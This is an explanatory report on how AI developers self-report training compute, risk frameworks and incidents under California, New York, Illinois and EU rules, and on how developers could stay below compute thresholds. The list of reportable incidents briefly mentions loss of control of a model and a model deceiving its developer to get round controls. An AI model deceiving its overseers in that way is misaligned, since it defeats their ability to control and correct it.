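# Accuracy of Self-Reported AI Data and the Gaming of Reporting Thresholds

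## What AI developers must report, and what brings them under the rules

Self-reported AI data are figures and statements that AI developers give about themselves and that no outsider has checked. They cover how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, how the company manages the model's risks, and what has gone wrong. Several governments now depend on such data. California has had a reporting law for the most powerful models since January 2026, New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also covers somewhat smaller models. The main duties in each law apply only above a certain size, and the developer does most of the measuring.

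### Why the rules count computing power

All four laws measure a model's size by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. During training, a developer feeds the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, through multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the three American states. A real run would take longer, since chips rarely hold their rated speed.

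Lawmakers want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so they use compute as a proxy. This relies on three correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors (researchers call this regularity a scaling law). Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. And a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it, or if it fails when many people rely on it. All three correlations are loose. Performance on a particular task can jump suddenly as loss falls, and on some tasks it has got worse. The harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how well prepared their targets are. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

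Their case for using it anyway is largely practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas testing abilities requires a finished model and counting users requires a released one. Compute also tracks spending. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out staff, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without a list of exemptions. They would use the threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would then use tests to decide what safeguards those models need. Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute is a good proxy and warns that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. They partly agree, because better algorithms get the same ability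 out of less compute, and techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would.

Heim and Koessler also call compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same algorithm gets a weaker model. That seems right, but only for developers who really do use less compute. A developer who performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations but records 0.9 × 10^26 loses no capability. Heim and Koessler also say that outsiders, above all the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could confirm the total without seeing the developer's secrets. California's law does not require anyone to do this, though the legislature evidently knew of the gap. The law requires the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, to consider whether people other than the developer can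 verify who is covered.

### Four laws and one rescinded order

The first American rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make the model misbehave). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the states kept the 10^26 threshold.

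California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month, the bill's drafters had by then dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A few months later, Illinois enacted SB 315, which follows the same template.

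California, New York and Illinois define the key terms almost identically. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, a developer that has begun training also qualifies if it intends to use that much. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The table follows the statute texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column is based on Heim and Koessler's summary.

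| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Revenue line for fuller duties | Over $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same | None |
| Due from every developer above the compute threshold | Transparency report at each release; incident reports | Same | Same | Notice to the European Commission; model evaluations; assessment and reduction of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity |
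| Added for large frontier developers | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular summaries on internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | No separate tier |
| Time limit for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report required for serious incidents |
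| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | August 2024, with duties phased in later |

The framework is a published account of how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The three states define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The company writes the framework itself and must follow it. The transparency report is shorter and comes out with each new model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs to include little more than a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months,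 or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

Developers must report only four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the wording of the first item, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable if it has not yet hurt anybody. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the time limit to 24 hours, and the report goes to the police or another suitable authority.

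The states' lists of required contents do not include compute or revenue, the two numbers that determine whether a company must report. New York comes closest to having a register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state's portal for large frontier developers opened on 10 November 2026, and they must sign up before 1 January. But the disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The Illinois statement covers the same information. Both states' offices may ask for more on their own forms, and New York's may also create further reporting duties by regulation, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). Until one of them requires compute and revenue figures, each company works out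 for itself whether it meets the thresholds. A guide in the National Law Review (2026) advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue. The advice is sensible, but the New York statute does not require developers to send the memorandum to the state. The European Act does require developers to report when the threshold is crossed.

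### Inaccurate reports and missing ones

Reporting under these laws can fail in two ways. A developer covered by the rules may file an inaccurate report. A developer may also avoid having to report by arranging its training runs, models or companies to stay below a reporting threshold, which is called threshold avoidance.

Someone can check an inaccurate report against a test log or an employee's account. Avoiding the reporting threshold leaves no report to check, and it may be lawful. For example, a company can stay under the threshold by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. Disguising one large run as several small ones would not be allowed, but the states' bans on false statements about catastrophic risk bind only frontier developers. To enforce them, an Attorney General would first have to show that the company was a frontier developer.

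Inaccurate data and threshold gaming can both affect the compute count. The state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training after the main run, in the total. If a developer mistakenly leaves those rounds out, it might calculate 0.95 × 10^26 when the correct figure is 1.05 × 10^26, and wrongly conclude that it is below the 10^26 threshold. The error is in an internal spreadsheet, and its only outward effect is that the developer files no report.

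Inaccuracy in the reports that do appear comes in four kinds, which an invented developer, Larkmoor, can illustrate.

- Omission is leaving out something that matters. Larkmoor tests a model in five ways for help with biological weapons, and its transparency report summarises the four tests that went well.
- Inconsistency is a conflict between two of a developer's own statements. Larkmoor's published description of a model puts its training compute at 8 × 10^25 operations; a slide for investors three months later has 1.3 × 10^26. Nobody need have lied, since the slide may include later training that the description left out, but the threshold lies between the two figures.
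- Favourable framing is a true statement that leaves a wrong impression. Larkmoor reports that its model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests. That was the rate when testers asked once. When they rephrased each request up to ten times, the model answered a third of them.
- Falsehood is a statement that is simply untrue. Larkmoor writes that outside evaluators tested the model before release, when nobody outside the company had touched it.

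Anyone with both documents can spot the inconsistency, but only an insider or someone with access to the records can see that the fifth test is missing. The law also treats these problems differently. All three states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Violations can lead to a fine, but the states excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Larkmoor's claim about evaluators would plainly be prohibited, and the 98 per cent figure might be, depending on what the company knew about the rephrased requests. Some omissions are lawful, because developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

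### Who checks the reports today

At the end of 2026, very few of these items must be checked by anyone outside the company. California's is the only one of the three state laws in force, and it requires an agency to review only one kind of report, the critical safety incident report, which goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute does not specify what the review involves. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use, so the reviewer starts from the developer's own account. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office may review those reports, so it has some chance of learning about an event that a developer did not report.

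The California law does not require anyone to verify the remaining documents (the frameworks, the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use) or the compute total and revenue figure that brought the company under it. Some large developers bring in outside evaluators before a release, but the public learns how far those evaluators were involved from the developer's own transparency report. In Europe, too, providers above the threshold carry out the required model evaluations themselves.

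New York is beginning to set up independent checks. Companies there will report to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026). On paper, Illinois goes furthest towards independent verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law's audit requirement with earlier laws' reliance on self-reported compliance. The law also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, expressly so that others can verify claims about the models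 more easily.

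## How training compute is counted, and why totals differ

A developer calculates its training compute from figures it already has, such as the size of the model or the number of chips it used. No standard method existed in 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, and neither California nor New York has prescribed one since. The most detailed official instructions are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. The annex describes two methods, and developers may use either.

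### Counting from the model and from the chips

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. That gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, trains a new model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13). At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the European threshold but just short of the American states' threshold of 10^26.

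The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so for those only the active parameters should be counted. If Larkmoor's model had 2 trillion parameters with 500 billion active, counting all of them would give 3.6 × 10^26, four times the correct total.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. The European Commission's guidelines treat this work as negligible when the parameter count is well above a twelfth of that length, a test that practically any model passes. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of the parameter count. The width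 might be 18,000 for a model of this size, in which case the missing work would add about 4 per cent to the formula's total for passages of 8,000 tokens and nearly 60 per cent for passages of 128,000. The omission matters little if Larkmoor trains on long passages only briefly.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

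Larkmoor used 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 60 days. At peak speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10^26 operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Larkmoor's averaged only 35 per cent of their peak speed, so the total was 9.1 × 10^25. Counts of a real training run would seldom agree this closely.

Utilisation is the weak point. At 39 per cent the run would cross 10^26, and at the 50 per cent that the Commission assumes in its worked examples it would reach 1.3 × 10^26. The word also has two meanings, which developers can confuse. Monitoring software may show that the chips were busy 95 per cent of the time, but the formula uses the share of peak arithmetic they achieved. A developer that enters 95 per cent by mistake gets 2.5 × 10^26. Doing both counts is an easy way to catch such mistakes, but the guidelines require only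 one.

### Which operations belong in the total

AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same wording to define total training compute. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Neither statute allows an error margin. The Commission starts with a broader rule, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

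Reinforcement learning takes Larkmoor's total over the threshold. In this stage the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever worked. Larkmoor uses 1.8 × 10^25 operations on this stage, a fifth of the main run, which raises the total to 1.08 × 10^26. Engineers could reasonably disagree about how many of these operations to count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if Larkmoor trains on only one in six of the tokens its model generates, two-thirds of the 1.8 × 10^25 went on generating attempts. An engineer who counts only the operations that changed the model gets 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The states' phrase, "computing for" reinforcement learning, fits the larger figure better, as does the Commission's general rule, although that rule exempts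 the training of reward models, the separate models that some developers use for grading.

Heim and Koessler would leave reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, out of the count. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They added that the research linking compute to performance covers only the main run, and that developers fine-tune models too often for a recount each time to be practical. Their argument that later training uses little compute is much weaker now, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason. Under their rule, Larkmoor's total would stay at 9 × 10^25.

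The states' wording has no cut-off at release, so a model that comes out at 9.7 × 10^25 could cross the line through later updates. The Commission also treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, and expects the developer to keep tracking the total. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company fine-tuning another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For Larkmoor's main run, that would be 3 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model is above the European threshold, the test becomes a third of 10^25, roughly a ninth of the Larkmoor figure.

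US state and EU rules differ more clearly on synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. The state definitions do not mention it. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples that the developer throws away, unless the data are publicly accessible. If Larkmoor's earlier model, of the same size, wrote 5 trillion tokens and Larkmoor kept a tenth of them, the Commission would add 5 × 10^24 operations for all 5 trillion. Counting only the tokens Larkmoor kept would add 5 × 10^23. The Commission would not count the compute used to train the earlier model. It exempts the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another.

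Failed runs and experiments are harder to classify. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a synthetic-data experiment whose results the developer discards, so an abandoned trial run does not count. Suppose Larkmoor's main run goes wrong and the engineers return to a copy saved six days earlier, discarding 9 × 10^24 operations of training. Those operations probably fall under the exemption, though the guidelines do not address the case. In the states, it depends on whether "the original training run" includes the part that the engineers undid. A hardware count would include the six days unless someone subtracted them, whereas a count based on the tokens used to train the finished model would leave them out.

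Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters, and the Commission then adds up the compute used to train all of them. If Larkmoor merged two versions that shared a base trained with 7 × 10^25, each with 10^25 of later training, the total would be 9 × 10^25 with the base counted once and 1.6 × 10^26 with it counted twice. Counting it once seems right, since the chips did that work only once, but the guidelines do not specify which method to use. Under the state statutes, merging may be a "material modification", but the statutes do not define that term.

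Low-precision arithmetic uses shorter, less exact numbers, and many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally. The states refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which appears to have the same effect. The law is therefore fairly clear, but a developer can easily double or halve the total by mistake if the peak speed in the hardware formula is for a different precision from the one used to calculate utilisation.

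Recomputation is another large item. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If Larkmoor did this throughout, it would add about two operations to the usual six, or 3 × 10^25 over the main run, and calculated utilisation of the same chips would rise from 35 to 47 per cent. The Commission leaves recomputation out. The state laws do not mention it, but read literally they would include it, because Larkmoor would have used those operations to train the model.

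The compute a finished model uses to answer people does not count toward any existing threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the threshold rules and found none that imposes a duty based on that compute.

### Seven principles for a stricter count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a wider count, chiefly to make it harder to manipulate. The paper responds to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, that would exclude recomputation and discarded branches of development. Heim and Koessler had recommended following that guidance. Larkmoor's figures show how much each of the paper's seven principles would change the count.

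1. Count everything the developer spends on the project. This brings in recomputation, the six lost days and, say, 2 × 10^25 operations of trial runs for this model, as well as the synthetic data. Larkmoor's total becomes 1.72 × 10^26. If Larkmoor had trained a teacher model for distillation, that would count too. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, without the cost of the stronger model from which it learned. DeepSeek did state that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, so this was a narrow count and not a false one.
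2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others. A Larkmoor model built on somebody else's open model worth 4 × 10^25 would count 4 × 10^25 less. The Commission does the reverse when a developer builds existing parameters into a model, and includes the compute behind them. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released openly in, for instance, the previous six months.
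3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society. Training the model to refuse criminal requests might cost Larkmoor 10^24 operations, so the honest saving is small. But the states count all fine-tuning, and a developer under this principle would have a reason to relabel it. If Larkmoor called half of its reinforcement learning safety work, the states' figure of 1.08 × 10^26 would drop to 9.9 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues see the danger and would require a justification that an auditor can check.
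4. Allow reasonable estimates. Larkmoor cannot know how much compute another company's closed model used to answer its queries, but it can work back from the price. The principle leaves the acceptable error to regulators, and for Larkmoor even 10 per cent either way gives a range from 9.7 × 10^25 to 1.19 × 10^26.
5. Require an itemised report. This changes no total, yet it may be the most useful of the seven, because a regulator who disagrees about the lost days can add them back.
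6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which brings a developer under the rules. If Larkmoor paid people to write the text that its earlier model generated, it would spend more money and less compute. New York's original bill had a cost test, but it worked the other way: a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26, Larkmoor's model would have cost around $76 million and escaped. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed that test, along with a clause that covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Removing the cost test widened the definition, and removing the clause narrowed it.
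7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. A rule could then change between the day Larkmoor plans a run and the day it finishes. In its yearly review of the definitions, California's Department of Technology must also consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them.

### How far honest developers could differ

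The table applies all three sets of rules to Larkmoor's hypothetical project. "Not mentioned" means the statutes contain no mention of the item or of an exemption for it.

| Part of the project | Operations | SB 53 and RAISE Act | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 9.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: changing the model | 0.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
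| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Six lost days | 0.9 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Probably not | Yes |
| Recomputation | 3.0 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Trial runs | 2.0 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Total | | 0.96 or 1.08 × 10^26, or more | 1.13 × 10^26 | 1.72 × 10^26 |

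The highest total is about 1.8 times the lowest, although all the totals describe the same work and nobody has lied. A project with more experiments would show a wider gap.

Estimation error also makes totals differ. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If the true total under its rules is 1.13 × 10^26, reports of 8.7 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 are both within the margin, though one is nearly double the other. Both are far above the European threshold of 10^25, so the difference does not matter there for Larkmoor, but it would for a developer using a tenth of the compute. Under the guidelines, developers are to estimate their total before the main run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 only has to keep monitoring,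 even though its true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. Developers that notify must describe their method and give the total to two significant figures, which is more precision than the margin supports.

Heim and Koessler thought the details of counting were not critical, because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. They are largely right about the leading companies. With Larkmoor's proportions, the choice of which items to count affects whether a company is covered in the American states only if its main run is between about 5.2 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^25, and a company growing at that pace passes through the range in about five months. But a company that trains one model of that size and then stops could stay uncovered as long as it keeps using a narrow count. No one could tell from the total alone whether it chose that count in good faith or to stay below the threshold.

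## Ways to keep a model below a compute threshold

A developer can build a strong model without crossing a compute threshold by getting the same ability from fewer operations, or by moving operations to a stage that the law does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, analyse four such techniques. They wrote when the American rule was still Executive Order 14110, and later laws have closed some of the gaps they found. Their legal and technical evidence shows that developers could use these techniques, but not that any have.

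| Route | Estimated saving in training compute | Remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose | American states now | European Union now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of an existing model | None, once a rule counts both stages | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original training | Closed for a single developer | Closed for a single developer |
| Reuse of an existing model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its teacher is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Open | Open, but the Commission can designate a model by its abilities |
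| Expansion of a smaller model | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | Closed only if the stages add up to more than the threshold | Same, with the same power to designate |
| More compute when the model runs | About 100 times; 1,000 to 10,000 times in maths and coding | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it | Open | Open, with the same power to designate |

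### Training in stages

Suppose Larkmoor has an older model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. Training a better one from scratch would take 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the American states' threshold of 10^26. Larkmoor instead trains the old model on general text for another 4 × 10^25 operations and calls this fine-tuning. If a rule counts each stage separately, neither reaches the threshold. The executive order left this gap because it did not mention fine-tuning. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have closed only part of it, since it counted fine-tuning only on models already over 10^26.

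Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less compute than retraining and mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. To separate it from "disguised model retraining", Pistillo and Villalobos used a scaling law from the 2022 Chinchilla study. Under that law, loss falls roughly with the 0.15 power of compute, so lowering loss by 2 per cent takes 14.4 per cent more compute. Smaller improvements are hard to tell from noise. They rounded the figure up and proposed counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. But they also cite UL2R, a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of its original compute, which a 15 per cent threshold would miss.

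The states and the European Commission chose a blunter rule and count all later training by the same developer toward the total. Larkmoor's total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, whatever it calls the second stage. The rule is less clear if a second company does the later training. New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If an unrelated company added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open Larkmoor model of 9 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26, but on one reading neither company would be a frontier developer. They could not lawfully plan this together, because the New York State Legislature defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". In Europe, work done on behalf of the original provider counts as the provider's own. The one-third test applies to an independent company, and the European Commission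 defends that test in its *General FAQ* as leaving most developers free to adapt models.

Model expansion also works in stages. The developer trains a small model, adds untrained parameters, and then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. In experiments collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, one method saved 22.5 per cent of the compute for a version of GPT-2 and 44.7 per cent for a version of BERT, both early language models. Another method saved 76.4 per cent for an image model. These models are tiny by current standards, and the savings might not hold at 10^26 operations.

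If expansion saved half the compute, Larkmoor could use 8 × 10^25 operations in total to get a model that would otherwise have needed 1.6 × 10^26. Adding up the stages does not help, because 8 × 10^25 is the correct total. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if regulators want to be cautious. That seems too rough, because the rule would cover a developer that saved only 20 per cent on a model that would otherwise have needed 6.3 × 10^25, but not one that saved as much through better data.

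### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation passes ability from an existing model, the teacher, to a new one, the student. Two related techniques apply to agents that learn by trial and error. In kickstarting, a new agent learns from demonstrations by trained agents and may outperform them. Reincarnation uses earlier agents to shorten the training of a new one.

The figure of ten times less compute roughly summarises varied results. Some results are for model size instead of training compute. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its BERT teacher. Among the results for compute, the best distilled models in one set of experiments needed 60 per cent less than ordinary ones, and a model called MiniMA needed 50 times less than its teacher. Kickstarted agents matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and eventually performed 42 per cent better. Reincarnated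 agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, and two to five times less to surpass it.

If a student model could outperform its teacher, a developer could use a teacher below the threshold to produce the equivalent of a model above it. The clearest evidence that students can do this comes from agents that learn by trial and error, but language models may not behave the same way. An easier method is to train a teacher above the threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos call the "incognito" model, and never sell it. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the European version, in which the developer keeps the teacher off the EU market and sells only the student there.

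The Commission's later guidelines leave room for this because they exempt the teacher's own training from the student's total. Suppose Larkmoor's teacher took 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train, nearly eleven times the European threshold, and then wrote 5 trillion tokens of private training text. Writing the text took 5 × 10^24 operations, which count towards the student's total. Training a student of 100 billion parameters on it takes another 3 × 10^24, for a total of 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead treats distilled models as inheriting the compute of the original. That reading is hard to sustain for the systemic-risk threshold, because the guidelines' list of exemptions names the training of parent models. As Harned points out, the Commission can also designate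 a model because of its abilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This safeguard works only if someone first notices how capable the student is.

In the three states, training the teacher makes Larkmoor a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. It would still not have to produce a transparency report for the student, which is the product people use. Another company that trained a student on answers collected from Larkmoor's model would have no duties.

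### New York's abandoned distillation clause

New York law briefly covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Mondaq. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, or a model distilled from one of those if the smaller model's own computing cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that used a larger model or its output to produce a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The developer had to calculate the cost of the final training run from average published cloud prices.

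Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that rate, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold, so the clause covered much smaller models than the rest of the law did. It still would not have covered Larkmoor's student model, because the final run cost only about $2 million and the teacher model, at $76 million, cost too little to count as a frontier model.

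The clause also covered less copying by outsiders than it appeared to, because the act's duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered distilled models from companies the law already regulated.

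The distillation clause never took effect. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole original article, and Cooley confirms that the final text has no such clause. New York's regulator might restore some of what the clause would have covered through its rulemaking power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this power with California's reliance on its legislature. A rule requiring developers to name the teacher models used for their distilled models would probably fit within that power, but changing the definition of a frontier model looks like a task for New York's legislature.

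### More compute when the model runs

A developer can also train a weaker model and use more compute each time it answers a question. The model might reason at length, or produce hundreds of answers from which a program picks the best. In results that Pistillo and Villalobos compiled, taking ten times as many samples improved scores on a mathematics test about as much as five times more training did. On a coding test, a thousand times more run-time compute had the same effect as over a hundred times more training. For general tasks, they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request replaces about 100 times the training compute, after which the gains level off. With that extra compute per request, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26.

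*Beyond Training* found in 2026 that no existing threshold counts these operations. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. (Their worked example raises compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15, which is four factors of ten, not three as they write.) This would be difficult to carry out because users often decide how much compute to use on a question. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who asks for one answer and above it for another who asks for a thousand.

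They doubt that many developers would choose this route, because it makes every answer more expensive. The expense should deter a company that serves millions of people, but it would matter much less to someone who needs a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one piece of software.

Developers can also combine several models at run time, which changes no parameters and so adds no new training to count. Harned describes Mixture of Agents, a system in which six openly available language models build on one another's answers. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that estimates which answers people would prefer. However, a high score on a test of preference is poor evidence of dangerous ability.

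### Training in many places

Decentralised training spreads one run over several data centres, which exchange updates as the model learns. It can help a developer conceal a run, but it does not reduce the legal total, because the states and the Commission count operations wherever they take place. In late 2024, Dean Ball, an American policy writer, explained in the Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* how it could defeat proposed rules that would have made data centres identify their largest customers. A developer could divide a run into three or four parts and stay below the reporting level at each site.

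Ball thought it would be technically hard to split training across sites, because the sites must keep billions of changing parameters in sync and signals take time to travel between them. He did not know whether the method would work across data centres with different owners or different chips, and he was not much worried about the leading companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the same period, goes further and calls secret frontier training "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive about fraud at the largest scale, but it does not apply to distillation or run-time compute, which developers can use to stay below a threshold without lying.

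### New models, new versions and models of another kind

Renaming a model has little effect on its compute count. If Larkmoor continues to train Larkmoor 4 and sells the result as Larkmoor 5, the states and the European Commission still add together the compute from all the training stages. The Commission treats a model as new only if it starts with a new large pre-training run, the main run that builds general abilities.

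Relabelling has more effect on the duties that come with each release. In the states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If it presents a new model as a minor version, it can skip the report. New York's statute does not define a substantial modification. Large developers set their own test and must explain it in their frameworks. Larkmoor's framework might set the line at 10 per cent more training compute per update. The company could then release monthly updates that each added 3 per cent of the original training compute, 36 per cent over the year, without publishing a new report. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent rule would catch this, because it adds updates together. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

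Europe is less exposed to this problem because providers of models above the threshold must assess risks throughout a model's life and keep their documentation current. Larkmoor might still do a new pre-training run and sell the result under the old name. The guidelines imply that the result is a new model, but the regulator would need the training records to discover the new run.

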